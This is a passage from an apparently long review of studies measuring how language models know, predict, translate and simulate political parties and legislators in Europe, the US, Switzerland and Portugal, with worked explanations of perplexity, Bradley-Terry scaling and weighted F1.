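GPT-4o was most reliable on the two parties furthest from the centre. Lachenmaier and colleagues draw a slightly different conclusion, that the model's knowledge is firmer for the two parties on the right, because it was consistently wrong about some positions of the SPD and Die Linke but none of the CDU/CSU or the AfD. Both observations are true, since the model was also rarely right every time about a CDU/CSU position.

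This pattern may have at least two causes that have little to do with how much text the model was trained on. First, the AfD's positions on Europe are easy to guess. A model will usually be right if it answers that the party opposes whatever gives the EU more power, just as it will usually be right if it answers that Die Linke opposes buying weapons. The positions of the SPD and the CDU/CSU depend more on the issue. Second, GPT-4o tended to hedge about the SPD and the CDU/CSU. When asked whether the SPD wanted the EU to allow more genetically modified crops, it replied that views within the party can differ.

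Another problem with the rejection rates is that GPT-4o sometimes rejected false claims about the AfD even when its direct answers showed little knowledge. Where those answers had been mostly wrong or no better than chance, it rejected the false claim all three times for 25% of questions about the AfD, 8% about the CDU/CSU and none about the other two parties. The AfD figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 questions, but the pattern is a reason to trust the direct questions more than the rejections as a measure of knowledge.

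The little evidence on party positions in Germany points away from the centre. In the European Parliament, the far-right AfD belonged to ID, the group with the lowest score in the name-only test. These results are compatible because GPT-4o is a much larger model than Llama3-8B, and "the AfD is against the euro" appears in far more texts than any ordinary AfD member's name alongside that of a European group.

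### Putting legislators in order

In a third line of research, researchers ask models to place individual legislators on a left-right scale. This work started with the United States Senate, whose members are all well known compared with most members of the European Parliament.

Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 two senators at a time, with their names, parties and states, and asked which was more conservative. They did this for all 5,151 possible pairs and repeated the whole exercise three times. To turn the answers into a scale they used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives every senator i a score λᵢ such that the probability of the model choosing i over j is

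P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ))

If two senators have the same score, each wins half the time. If their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring senator wins about 88% of the time.

The researchers compared the resulting scale with DW-NOMINATE, which political scientists calculate from roll-call votes. The correlation was 0.967, but much of that reflects the difference between the parties rather than knowledge of individual senators. On DW-NOMINATE every Democrat in that Senate is to the left of every Republican, and the prompt gave each senator's party, so a model using only party labels would still get a high correlation. Within the parties, the correlation was 0.838 for Democrats and 0.649 for Republicans.

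Nine of the ten senators whose rankings by votes and by ChatGPT differed most were Republicans, but they include some of the most famous, so the differences do not show that ChatGPT knew Republicans less well. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, was the 38th most conservative senator by votes and the 2nd most conservative according to ChatGPT, which was obviously trained on plenty of text about him. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model picked up senators' public stances towards Donald Trump, which votes do not capture. Bernie Sanders is a similar case on the left. He sometimes votes against the Democrats because they are too moderate for him, which moves him towards the centre on DW-NOMINATE, while ChatGPT put him at the far left, where most people would. When the researchers compared the model's scale with three existing measures at once, it was most closely related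 to how political activists see the senators.

The model had therefore stored something closer to a senator's reputation than to their voting record. The two usually agree well enough for famous politicians, but an obscure politician may have no reputation for the model to store.

Later work has confirmed the basic result with other methods and models. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 to give each senator a number, and the numbers correlated highly with established measures. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, used the pairwise method to rank 123 US federal agencies with three open models. The rankings had correlations of between 0.80 and 0.90 with a survey of federal executives, and the largest model did best.

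A high correlation shows only that a model has the order roughly right, and the model can still be wrong about where anyone stands. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested these two abilities separately, using data on how much space eight parties in Japan and South Korea gave to different issues in their manifestos. It tested seven models on nine issues. The models correctly picked which of a country's four parties put the most emphasis on an issue 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for always naming the same party. They correctly placed a single party on a four-step scale from "not a stated priority" to "core priority" only 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always giving the lowest answer.

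The models mostly overstated how much priority parties gave to issues. They described an issue as a moderate or core priority in 72% of cases, but the manifestos supported this in 34%. Once the researchers put the correct values in the prompt, the models placed the parties correctly 95.6% of the time, so the models were able to use the scale. Attia and Chudziak think the training text caused the errors. People often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but they rarely state what percentage of a manifesto is about welfare.

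They chose the four largest parties in each country because a pilot had shown that models have "thin, unreliable knowledge of minor parties". This is one of the few direct observations about party size in this literature, but they give no figures. They also cite a 2025 study by Caliskan and colleagues in which models' estimates of party positions were less extreme than human coders'.

### Members of the Swiss parliament

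The closest thing to a test on ordinary legislators comes from Switzerland. Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, studied all 225 people who sat in the National Council, the lower house, between 2015 and 2019. They calculated each member's position from a random sample of 1,000 votes and asked several models to predict that position on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left). The prompt gave the member's name, party and party bloc.

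GPT-5 was off by 0.75 points on average. Giving every member their party's average score would have reduced the error to 0.30 points.

This comparison gives the party averages a slight advantage over GPT-5, because they come from the same voting data that the researchers used as the right answers and so are automatically on the right scale. GPT-5 had to estimate where on a ten-point scale a typical member of each party would fall. The prompt also included an instruction not to rely only on the party label, which was unhelpful in a parliament where the label is such a good guide. GPT-5 still got the order of the members nearly right, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.97 for the party averages. Attia and Chudziak also found good ordering combined with poor placement.

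Yuan and colleagues then tried to fill the gaps in the model's knowledge using a database of the Swiss parliament that links members to their parties, committees, speeches and proposals. For each member, their system looked up the relevant entries and added them to the prompt, either in raw form or summarised by GPT-5. This approach is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Retrieval made little difference to the average error, which fell from 0.75 to 0.72 in the best case. The entries on parties and committees helped most. Adding the proposals a member had sponsored slightly increased the average error, perhaps because there was too much material for the model to use well. But retrieval reduced the number of very bad predictions. The mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, fell from 1.06 to 0.74 in the best case.

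The researchers got better results with a much simpler prompt, which left out the database and included three other members with their correct scores. The average error fell to 0.61. Three examples give a model little information about 225 politicians, but they show how the scale works. So a good part of the original error probably came from how the model used the scale, not from missing knowledge of the members.

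The smaller models made larger errors. Qwen3-8B was off by 1.20 points, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a model developed in Switzerland, was off by 2.01. Even with the party in the prompt, Apertus was hardly better than giving every member the chamber's average score, which would have been off by 2.29.

The errors also differed by party. With retrieval, the predictions for the three smaller blocs near the centre were consistent, while those for the Social Democrats and the right-wing Swiss People's Party were more scattered. The Social Democrats were the hardest to place, and GPT-5 put them too far to the right with and without retrieval. One Social Democrat had a true score of 9.0, but GPT-5 predicted 6.5 without retrieval and 7.1 with it. Yuan and colleagues note that models tend to give moderate scores, which reduces accuracy most for members whose votes are far from the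 middle.

That looks like the pull towards a default position, which would make centrists easier to predict whatever the model knows about them. The Greens are an exception, because the best version of the system placed them further left than their votes did, rather than closer to the middle. Yuan and colleagues explain that the Greens have a reputation for being to the left of the Social Democrats but often moved towards the centre in these years to win allies. As with Sanders, the model's answer was closer to the reputation than to the votes.

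## How well models predict the language of different parties

The results of questioning a model depend partly on how it handles questions. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoided this by measuring how well models predict text that the parties produced themselves. A model should predict a party's text better if it was trained on plenty of similar text. Because every language model assigns probabilities to text, the method works on base models as well as post-trained ones. The method measures familiarity with a party's language, which is different from knowing who its members are or agreeing with them.

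### From probabilities to perplexity

The calculation uses the same penalty as pretraining, but with logarithms to base 2, so that the result is in bits. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text t is the sum of the penalties for its L tokens:

NLL(t) = Σ −log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a manifesto contains the sentence "We will cut debt", and a model gives its four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The penalties are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which add up to an NLL of 8 bits.

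Longer texts have a higher NLL simply because they contain more tokens. Perplexity (PPL) corrects for this by averaging over the tokens, and bits per character (BPC) by dividing by the number of characters, C:

PPL(t) = 2^(NLL(t)/L)

BPC(t) = NLL(t)/C

The example has a perplexity of 2^(8/4) = 4, as if the model had to choose between four equally likely words each time. It has 16 characters, which gives 0.5 bits per character. If the party had promised to cut "fees" instead, and the model gave that word a probability of only 1/64, this one unexpected word would raise the NLL to 12 bits and double the perplexity to 8.

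Models divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities are not comparable. Bits per character avoid this problem but depend on spelling. Lerner and Yvon note that the same word has three letters in Czech ("puč") and six in German ("Putsch"). For translated speeches, they therefore also divided the bits by the length of the English version, which gave similar results.

Neither kind of averaging fully removes the effect of length. Later words are easier to predict because the model has more context, and Lerner and Yvon found that longer texts had fewer bits per character. A party that gives long speeches would therefore look more familiar to the model than it is. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the texts in each language into 100 length ranges and sampled them so that every party had a similar mix of short and long texts. They left out parties with fewer than 100 texts.

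### Manifestos and party families

The researchers applied this matching to election manifestos from 2018 onwards, divided into sentences, and to debates in national parliaments from 2022 onwards. They also used a collection of European Parliament speeches in 21 languages from 2009 to 2011, but the tests use only the 23,386 sentences from 2011. The three collections cover 37 languages.

The researchers tested ten models: the base and post-trained versions of Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). They could not afford to run the largest versions of Qwen3 and Llama.

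In most languages, bits per character differed between parties by more than chance would explain. Most of the exceptions had little text, such as the Icelandic and Ukrainian manifestos, which had 63 texts per party.

Lerner and Yvon compared how well the models predict different kinds of party in ten languages in which the manifestos cover five party families. In each language, they gave 4 points to the family with the fewest bits per character, 3 to the next, and so on down to 0. They then averaged each family's points across the languages. If a model predicted all the families equally well, each would average about 2.0.

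| Party family | Lowest and highest score among the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Nationalist parties consistently did badly, and their score of 0.4 means that they came last in at least six of the ten languages. The scores use only the rank order, so they don't show how far behind these parties were. Some of the differences may also reflect differences between countries, because the English and Spanish manifestos each come from nearly 50 parties and must cover several countries.

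Liberal parties score no better than the left parties, although they often sit between social democrats and conservatives on a left-right scale. Models therefore don't seem to be most familiar with the language of the centre. Social democrats and conservatives are the two families that have most often led governments in Europe, which suggests that models predict the language of large, established parties best.

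### The Portuguese parties

Lerner and Yvon report results by party only for Portugal. The table shows the average NLL per text, in bits, for the base version of the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B. Because the texts have similar lengths, values can be compared between parties within a column, but not between columns.

| Party | Orientation | Speeches | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS | Centre-left | 521 | 117 |
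| PCP | Communist | 539 | 120 |
| PSD | Centre-right | 556 | 126 |
| PAN | Animal rights and environment | 570 | 113 |
| BE | Radical left | 574 | 125 |
| IL | Liberal | 579 | 127 |
| Chega | Far right | 592 | 141 |
| CDS-PP | Conservative | 596 | 124 |
| Livre | Green left | 598 | 122 |

Lerner and Yvon say that the radical-left BE and the far-right Chega do worst in both collections and the PS does best. This is right about Chega's manifestos, which have the highest NLL in all ten models, but it describes the speeches poorly. There, BE is in the middle of the table, while Livre and CDS-PP do about as badly as Chega, scoring within 2% of it in every model. The Communists are the best predicted party in four of the ten models and second best in the other six.

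Party size explains only part of this. The PS won 120 of the 230 seats in the 2022 election and the PSD won 77, but the Communists and their allies won only six, fewer than Chega's 12. Perhaps the Communists repeat phrases more often than other parties do, which would make their speeches easy to predict even if they rarely appear in the training text.

Livre had only one member of parliament between the 2022 and 2024 elections, so its result may largely reflect how one person speaks. An unusual speaker can have a large effect. In *Quantifying the Uniqueness and Divisiveness of Presidential Discourse*, Zhou, Meitus and colleagues (2024) used language models to estimate how unlikely each sentence from a US presidential candidate would be if another candidate were speaking. By this measure, Donald Trump's language differed more from that of the other Republicans than theirs did from that of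 the Democrats.

### Speeches in the European Parliament

Perplexity is almost the same for the two biggest groups in the European Parliament. The next table again uses the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and includes the number of seats each group held late in the 2009–2014 term. ALDE is the liberal group that later became Renew, and EFD was a Eurosceptic group co-led by Nigel Farage. The last column comes from an earlier translation experiment and runs from 0 to 7.

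| Group | Seats | Perplexity | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 274 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| S&D | 195 | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| ALDE | 85 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 21.0 | 1.1 |
| ECR | 56 | 21.6 | 4.3 |
| GUE/NGL (The Left) | 35 | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| EFD | 33 | 17.9 | 3.4 |
| Non-attached | 30 | 21.7 | 2.4 |

The differences look larger in perplexity than in bits per character. Perplexity is 23% higher for the non-attached members than for S&D, while bits per character are about 9% higher (1.02 compared with 0.94).

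These results are also evidence against a pull towards the middle of the left-right scale. Llama-3.1-70B predicts the speeches of ALDE, the group closest to the midpoint, less well than those of The Left. The results are more consistent with an advantage for large parties, since S&D and the EPP together held about 61% of the seats and probably account for much of the parliamentary text in any training corpus.

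EFD is a clear exception, with perplexity almost as low as the EPP's despite having about an eighth as many seats. This may be because EFD's members spoke in longer sentences, which are easier to predict per token. Lerner and Yvon used all the 2011 sentences here and did not match lengths between groups. Longer sentences could also have lowered the perplexity of S&D and the EPP, so the size of their advantage is uncertain too.

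Post-training hardly changes the pattern. The perplexities of the base and post-trained versions correlate at 0.99 for the Qwen and Llama models and 0.97 for Gemma. In Llama-3.1-70B, post-training raised perplexity from 17.7 to 20.4 on S&D's speeches and from 21.7 to 25.2 on those of non-attached members. Lerner and Yvon conclude that these disparities come from pretraining. Their evidence is convincing for the prediction of speeches, but it doesn't show how post-training affects a model's answers to political questions, which developers can train directly.

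### Translation quality

Translation can show whether a difference in perplexity affects what a model produces. For *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had the post-trained versions of the same five models translate the 2011 speeches from each of the 21 languages into the other 20, 420 language pairs in all. They compared the output with the Parliament's own translations using two automatic measures: sBLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases, and COMET, a trained model that scores translation quality. For each language pair they ranked the eight groups, gave them between 0 and 7 points and averaged the points. Equal treatment would give every group about 3.5.

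The EPP, S&D and ALDE generally got the best translations, and The Left and the non-attached members got the worst. The table above shows the COMET scores. The Greens' result depends on the measure, since they score 1.1 on COMET but 3.8 on sBLEU with the same model.

The differences between parties are modest in absolute terms. Llama-3.1-70B's English translations of S&D speeches averaged 41.6 on sBLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, and its translations of speeches by The Left averaged 39.8. Scores varied much more by source language, averaging 48.7 for Spanish and 33.2 for Lithuanian.

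Groups also talk about different subjects, some of which are harder to translate. Lerner and Yvon used the parliamentary committee linked to each speech to indicate its topic, and found that political group still had a separate effect for most language pairs. Group also had an effect independent of the member's original language. They used only automatic measures and recommend that people check a smaller sample before anyone acts on the results.

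The 2026 paper connects the two experiments. A model that assigns a low probability to a good translation is unlikely to write it, so groups with higher perplexity should have lower translation scores. With the original sentence in the prompt, the rank correlation between the official translation's perplexity and the COMET score ranged from −0.64 to −0.95, depending on the model. Without the original sentence, so that perplexity measured only familiarity with the text, the correlation ranged from −0.43 to −0.88. The correlations with sBLEU were weaker.

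Each of these correlations compares only eight groups, even though the translation scores average over 420 language pairs. With eight points, chance would produce a rank correlation stronger than about ±0.74 roughly one time in twenty. When the original sentence was left out, only the Qwen models passed that threshold on COMET. Two groups also break the pattern. ALDE has a fairly high perplexity but good translations, while EFD has one of the lowest perplexities but only average translations. Perplexity alone is therefore a risky way to predict how well a model translates a particular party.

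### Other influences on perplexity

Perplexity depends on what a text is about and how it is written, as well as on how much similar text a model was trained on. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) lists topic, meaning, style and information density as things that affect predictability, and accounts for them by comparing languages on translations of the same sentences. Research on dialects can use a similar method. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares paired texts in Standard American English and African American English.

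Texts from different parties don't come in pairs that say the same thing in different words. A nationalist manifesto and a social democratic one make different promises. The 21 versions of each European Parliament speech allow a comparison between languages but not between political groups, because each sentence comes from only one group.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that perplexity is sensitive to rare tokens and spelling variants. Text from a party that often uses local place names or invented insults would have a higher perplexity than text from one that uses standard administrative language, even if the model had seen equal amounts of both.

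Looking at individual words would help to identify the cause. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical prompts and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the words that matter. This method could show whether Chega's high score comes from its political vocabulary or from something incidental, such as names. Researchers could also put different parties' policies into the same plain sentence and compare the probabilities, although this would test familiarity with the policies rather than with the parties' own language.

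Some of the speeches may have been in the training data, since European Parliament proceedings have been a standard resource for machine translation for about two decades. In their translation study, Lerner and Yvon found that only 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's translations matched the official version exactly, which they took as a sign of very little contamination. But training on a speech can make it easier for a model to predict, even if the model can't reproduce it word for word. If the proceedings were in the training data, predictions would probably improve most for the groups with the most speeches.

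### Equal perplexity as a standard of fairness

Lerner and Yvon hold that a fair model should predict every party's texts equally well. The difficulty is that some texts are inherently less predictable than others. For texts from party a, the average number of bits a model needs is

average NLL = H(a) + D(a)

H(a) is the entropy of the party's language, the number of bits that even a perfect model of that language would need. D(a) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra bits due to the model's errors. Only D(a) reflects how well the model has learned the party's language.

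Suppose one party writes in stock phrases, with an entropy of 0.90 bits per character, and another writes more inventively, with an entropy of 0.98. A perfect model's scores would match these entropies, so it would fail a test that requires equal perplexity for both parties. A model that scored 1.00 on both would pass, even though its error on the stock phrases (0.10) would be five times its error on the inventive text (0.02).

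Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, propose a standard that avoids this problem. They require a model's output to diverge from the real data by approximately the same amount for each group. The perfect model in the example would count as fair under this standard. However, nobody knows the entropy of a party's language, so the divergence cannot be calculated from perplexity alone. Vérine and colleagues instead compared generated samples with real ones, using photographs of faces and Wikipedia biographies grouped by gender.

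Their experiments also suggest that equal perplexity wouldn't guarantee equally good output. Models trained to have similar losses for men and women still did not always produce equally good results for both, and a language model's perplexity is calculated from its loss, the negative log-likelihood. The most consistent method was to train on whichever group currently had the higher loss. In one image model, this nearly eliminated the gap between the groups, but recall, the share of real variety that the model could reproduce, fell from 91.7% to 86.6% for the group that had previously had the best results. A developer who used this method on political text might improve predictions for nationalist parties but worsen them for social democrats.

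## Simulating the votes of individual politicians

A model can be familiar with a party's language and still be bad at predicting how its members vote. Kreutner and colleagues tested vote prediction directly and found that models were most accurate on members of S&D and Renew and least accurate on members of ID. This order mostly reflects how often each group votes in favour of proposals, so it is not strong evidence that models simulate centre politicians best.

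### How the simulation worked

Earlier simulations with language models, such as *Political Actor Agent*, covered the US Congress, where a model has only two parties to tell apart. Kreutner and colleagues took their data from HowTheyVote.eu, a website that publishes the European Parliament's roll-call results. They chose 47 votes from 2024 that each had a press release and its own debate. In these votes, 710 members made 27,770 decisions. The selection left out the year's migration and asylum laws, which shared a single debate.

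Each prompt began with a persona. One version listed the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. The other contained a summary by Llama3-70B of the member's English Wikipedia article.

The prompt then gave the title of the proposal and one speech from each group's representative. The researchers put the speeches in random order and removed the names of politicians, parties and groups. They used speeches because official summaries and press releases mostly present a proposal favourably. The speeches averaged nearly 1,500 characters and made up most of the prompt. The model then had to answer FOR, AGAINST or ABSTENTION, immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

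The four models were two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). The first vote took place on 16 January 2024, after the cut-off for Llama's training data, so the Llama models should not have seen the results. Qwen's cut-off is not public, but the Qwen models generally did slightly worse than Llama models of similar size, so they are unlikely to have seen the results either. The researchers ran every prompt three times, and the models gave the same answer all three times in 87.1% of cases.

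Llama3-70B with the list of attributes and reasoning achieved the highest weighted F1 score, 0.793. In the same set-up, Qwen-72B scored 0.789, Llama3-8B 0.728 and Qwen-7B 0.670. The majority baseline, which always predicts FOR, scored 0.666.

Longer biographies didn't help the large models. With Wikipedia summaries instead of attributes, Llama3-70B's score fell to 0.779.

### What weighted F1 rewards

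F1 measures how well a model predicts one kind of answer. Precision is the share of the model's FOR predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real FOR votes that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted score is the average of the F1 scores for FOR, AGAINST and ABSTENTION, with each answer weighted by its share of the real votes.

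Suppose a model always answers FOR, and a share p of the real votes are FOR. Its precision is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 for FOR is 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 for the other two answers is zero. Since FOR has a weight of p, the result is

weighted F1 = 2p²/(1 + p)

About 77% of the real votes were FOR, so the formula gives 0.67, in line with the reported baseline. It gives 0.85 for the invented Leena Varik, who votes FOR nine times out of ten, and 0.14 for Bruno Salvi, who votes FOR three times out of ten.

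Kreutner and colleagues report the baseline for each group as well as the model's score. The formula can also be solved for the share of FOR votes that each baseline implies.

| Group | FOR votes (implied) | Always FOR | Llama3-70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | 94% | 0.909 | 0.924 | +0.015 |
| Renew | 93% | 0.901 | 0.900 | −0.001 |
| Greens/EFA | 84% | 0.768 | 0.867 | +0.099 |
| EPP | 84% | 0.762 | 0.804 | +0.042 |
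| GUE/NGL (The Left) | 66% | 0.521 | 0.711 | +0.190 |
| ECR | 45% | 0.283 | 0.592 | +0.309 |
| ID | 30% | 0.135 | 0.529 | +0.394 |

A baseline that always answers FOR ranks the seven groups by accuracy in the same order as the model, with S&D and Renew highest and the far right lowest. The ranking alone therefore does not show that the model understands some groups better than others. The model does no better than the baseline for Renew, and it improves on the baseline most for ID and ECR, the groups it predicts least accurately.

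The mainstream groups had less room for improvement because their baselines were already high. But the pattern remains if each group's gain is divided by the distance between its baseline and a perfect score. The model achieved 40% to 46% of the possible improvement for The Left, the Greens, ECR and ID, 18% for the EPP, 16% for S&D and none for Renew.

The large gains for the far right still overstate what the model can do, because always answering FOR is an especially bad strategy for ID. If half of ID's votes were AGAINST, a program that always answered AGAINST would score 0.33 on ID. Much of the model's gain could therefore come from the rule that ID members tend to vote AGAINST.

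Mainstream groups vote FOR so often partly because proposals usually reach a final vote after the governing groups have negotiated a text they can support. According to EUmatrix, which analyses voting in the Parliament, the EPP was on the winning side in 94% of more recent votes. A set of proposals that the governing groups had rejected would produce a very different baseline.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) uses such a set for the United Nations Security Council. Models vote as one of the five permanent members on resolutions that were not adopted. A model gets +1 if it predicts support where the country voted against, −1 for the reverse, and +0.5 or −0.5 for errors involving abstentions. A positive total means that the model overstates the country's support. The same scoring would show whether a model predicts too many yes votes or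 too many no votes for each European group.

### Where the predictions went wrong

Llama3-70B predicted too many FOR votes and almost no abstentions, although 6% of the real votes were abstentions. It correctly predicted the group line 86.3% of the time, or 90.2% excluding cases where the group line was to abstain.

The model's errors differ between groups. S&D's majority opposed only two of the 47 proposals, so most errors on its members came from individuals breaking with the group, which the model rarely predicted. For ECR, The Left and ID, the model often got the group's position wrong. It overestimated ECR's support for environmental laws and The Left's support for measures on Ukraine and on digital services that collect citizens' data. It also made the opposite error with ID, predicting opposition to laws on ozone-depleting substances and consumer information that the group supported.

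The model seems to have made this last mistake by applying a stereotype of the far right as hostile to environmental law, since a model that always votes yes would not have made it. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found something similar when it used six models to imitate more than 1,000 social media users during the 2024 US election. The models caricatured users on both sides, but they caricatured those on the right more.

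Two simpler methods provide a baseline for judging how much the personas contribute. Kreutner and colleagues classified each group's speech as positive or negative and gave all of the group's members the matching vote. This scored 0.762 when BERT, a much smaller and older language model trained for this task, did the classifying, and 0.755 when Llama3-70B did. The full simulation scored only modestly higher than both, though the simpler methods had an advantage because they were given each speech's group.

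BERT did better than the simulation on the EPP (0.823 compared with 0.804). On ID, Llama3-70B did better by classifying the group's speech (0.568) than by simulating its members (0.529). The simulation prompt included that speech but didn't identify its source, so part of the difficulty with ID may be working out which speaker the persona would agree with.

A model can also get a high weighted F1 while predicting the rarer answers poorly. Qwen-7B got its best score, 0.712, in a set-up where it answered FOR 95.1% of the time and correctly predicted only 19 abstentions. When it reasoned first, it answered FOR 83.7% of the time, correctly predicted 199 abstentions and got better at predicting AGAINST, but its weighted F1 fell to 0.697.

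### Yes-voting and missing knowledge

The groups with the most recognised members were not consistently the easiest to simulate, as they should be if stored knowledge of politicians explained the group scores. The rank correlation between the share of members that Llama3-8B recognised and its accuracy when given only their names is 0.43. The correlation is 0.46 with Llama3-70B's scores for full personas. With seven groups, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about ±0.79 one time in twenty, and both values are weaker than that.

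Even this weak relationship depends on ECR and ID, which come last on both measures. Among the other five groups the correlation is negative (−0.6 for Llama3-8B), because the model recognised few members of S&D and Renew but predicted their votes well.

Kreutner and colleagues also tested how much each personal detail helps, using only Llama3-8B. The next table shows the scores for prompts that gave a member's name alone, the name and European group, or the name and national party.

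| Group | Always FOR | Name only | Name and group | Name and national party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | 0.909 | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.887 |
| Renew | 0.901 | 0.883 | 0.896 | 0.867 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.785 |
| EPP | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.774 |
| GUE/NGL (The Left) | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.615 | 0.609 |
| ECR | 0.283 | 0.382 | 0.417 | 0.483 |
| ID | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.302 | 0.441 |
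| All members | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.718 | 0.722 |

The model mentioned the right group for 55% of the Greens, far more than for any other group. But when it was given only their names, its predictions of their votes were worse than always answering FOR, so any information it had about them did not help.

Names alone seem to help most with ECR and ID, whose members the model recognised least, but the scores don't show that the model used the names. Suppose a model ignores them and answers FOR, except that one time in twenty, at random, it answers AGAINST. Suppose also that ID votes 30% FOR, 50% AGAINST and 20% ABSTENTION, and Renew 93%, 5% and 2%. Compared with always answering FOR, the model's score for ID rises from 0.14 to 0.18, because its random AGAINST answers are often right, and its score for Renew falls from 0.90 to 0.88. The real scores moved in the same directions.

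Naming each member's national party nearly doubles ID's score, from 0.222 to 0.441, and raises ECR's from 0.382 to 0.483. S&D's score hardly changes and Renew's falls slightly. The gains suggest that the model either lacked information about some members' parties or did not use it.

The model lacked usable information about members of every group, including the governing ones. This barely reduced its accuracy for S&D and Renew, because its fallback answer, FOR, was usually right, but it reduced accuracy a lot for the far right. Most of the centre's apparent advantage therefore comes from how often its members vote yes, and missing knowledge matters mainly for politicians who often vote no.

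For politicians in ECR and ID, the national party helps predict votes more than the European group does, while for those in other groups the European group is slightly more useful. This is likely because ID's member parties often voted differently from one another, which makes the group's name less useful for predicting a vote than the name of a national party such as Lega.

Some of the improvement may come from repeating information the model already had. Full personas also improved the predictions for the 150 members whose group the model had mentioned without being given it. The model may therefore have information about a politician's group but not use it when simulating their votes.

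### Reversed speeches

The speeches might also have pushed the models towards FOR. Llama3-70B classified about 67% of them as supporting the proposal and 32% as opposing it. Kreutner and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite each speech to argue the opposite, using only information from the original. Three volunteers checked one rewritten speech for each proposal, and for 43 of the 47 a majority agreed that it took the opposite stance.

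Llama3-70B then simulated the votes again with the reversed speeches, using attribute personas and no reasoning. A slight bias towards AGAINST replaced the bias towards FOR, but the weighted F1 fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The members' details were evidently enough to predict many votes even with the speeches reversed.

Personas from The Left, ECR and ID switched to AGAINST much more often than those from S&D, Renew and the Greens, whose votes barely changed. Llama3-8B with reasoning showed the same contrast. The table gives the median share of votes that changed per proposal.

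| Group | FOR to AGAINST | AGAINST to FOR |
|---|---|---|
| S&D | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Greens/EFA | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Renew | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| EPP | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| GUE/NGL (The Left) | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| ECR | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| ID | 14.9% | 14.3% |

The second column is less informative for the mainstream groups because their personas had few AGAINST votes to change. But they had many FOR votes, and almost all of those stayed the same.

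Kreutner and colleagues suggest that models have trouble maintaining views that differ from their own, so arguments more easily sway a persona far from the model's default position. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates coalition talks in Belgium, makes the related argument that training on human feedback makes models neutral and agreeable, which conflicts with staying partisan. If this is the cause, teaching a model more facts about far-right politicians wouldn't solve the problem.

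The default position doesn't explain everything, though. Without a persona, Llama3-70B went from 43 FOR votes to 32 when the speeches were reversed. The S&D personas' votes shifted less, although the comparison is imperfect because the model reasoned before its own votes.

Switching votes may also be a reasonable response to the reversed speeches. Apart from the title, the speeches were the only description of the proposal, so reversing them changed what it appeared to do. A human expert would probably revise a prediction about an ID member more than one about an S&D member, because ID's position varies more from one law to the next. The researchers acknowledge that the rewritten speeches may also have differed in length and style.

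The subject of the vote also mattered. Personas from The Left, S&D and the Greens kept supporting proposals on employment and women's rights, even though most of the speeches now opposed them. Personas from Renew, the EPP, ECR and ID were more likely to switch on these proposals. The Left's personas switched more often on foreign affairs. A persona seems to hold its position best where its party has a clear reputation, and a party doesn't always need to be near the centre to have one.

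*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) examined how partisan personas respond to new information in five frontier models. None of the models changed its personas' beliefs as people do, and the failures were concentrated on topics tied to political identity. The same persona could fail in opposite ways on questions about its own party and the opposing one. A model that can reproduce a partisan's views may therefore still be poor at simulating how that person would react to a debate.

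### Predicting a vote from the member's own speech

Yang and colleagues found a different ranking using EuroParlVote, a dataset they built that links about 22,000 speeches to roll-call votes from seven years. The models they tested also predicted the votes of Renew and S&D members well, but most were more accurate for the far right than for the far left. GPT-4o correctly predicted about 86% of the votes by ID members and 75% of those by members of The Left.

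The model reads the member's own speech, so it doesn't need to guess what an ID member would think. The researchers also dropped abstentions and balanced the test set, with 774 votes FOR and 774 AGAINST. A model that always answered FOR would therefore score 50% overall.

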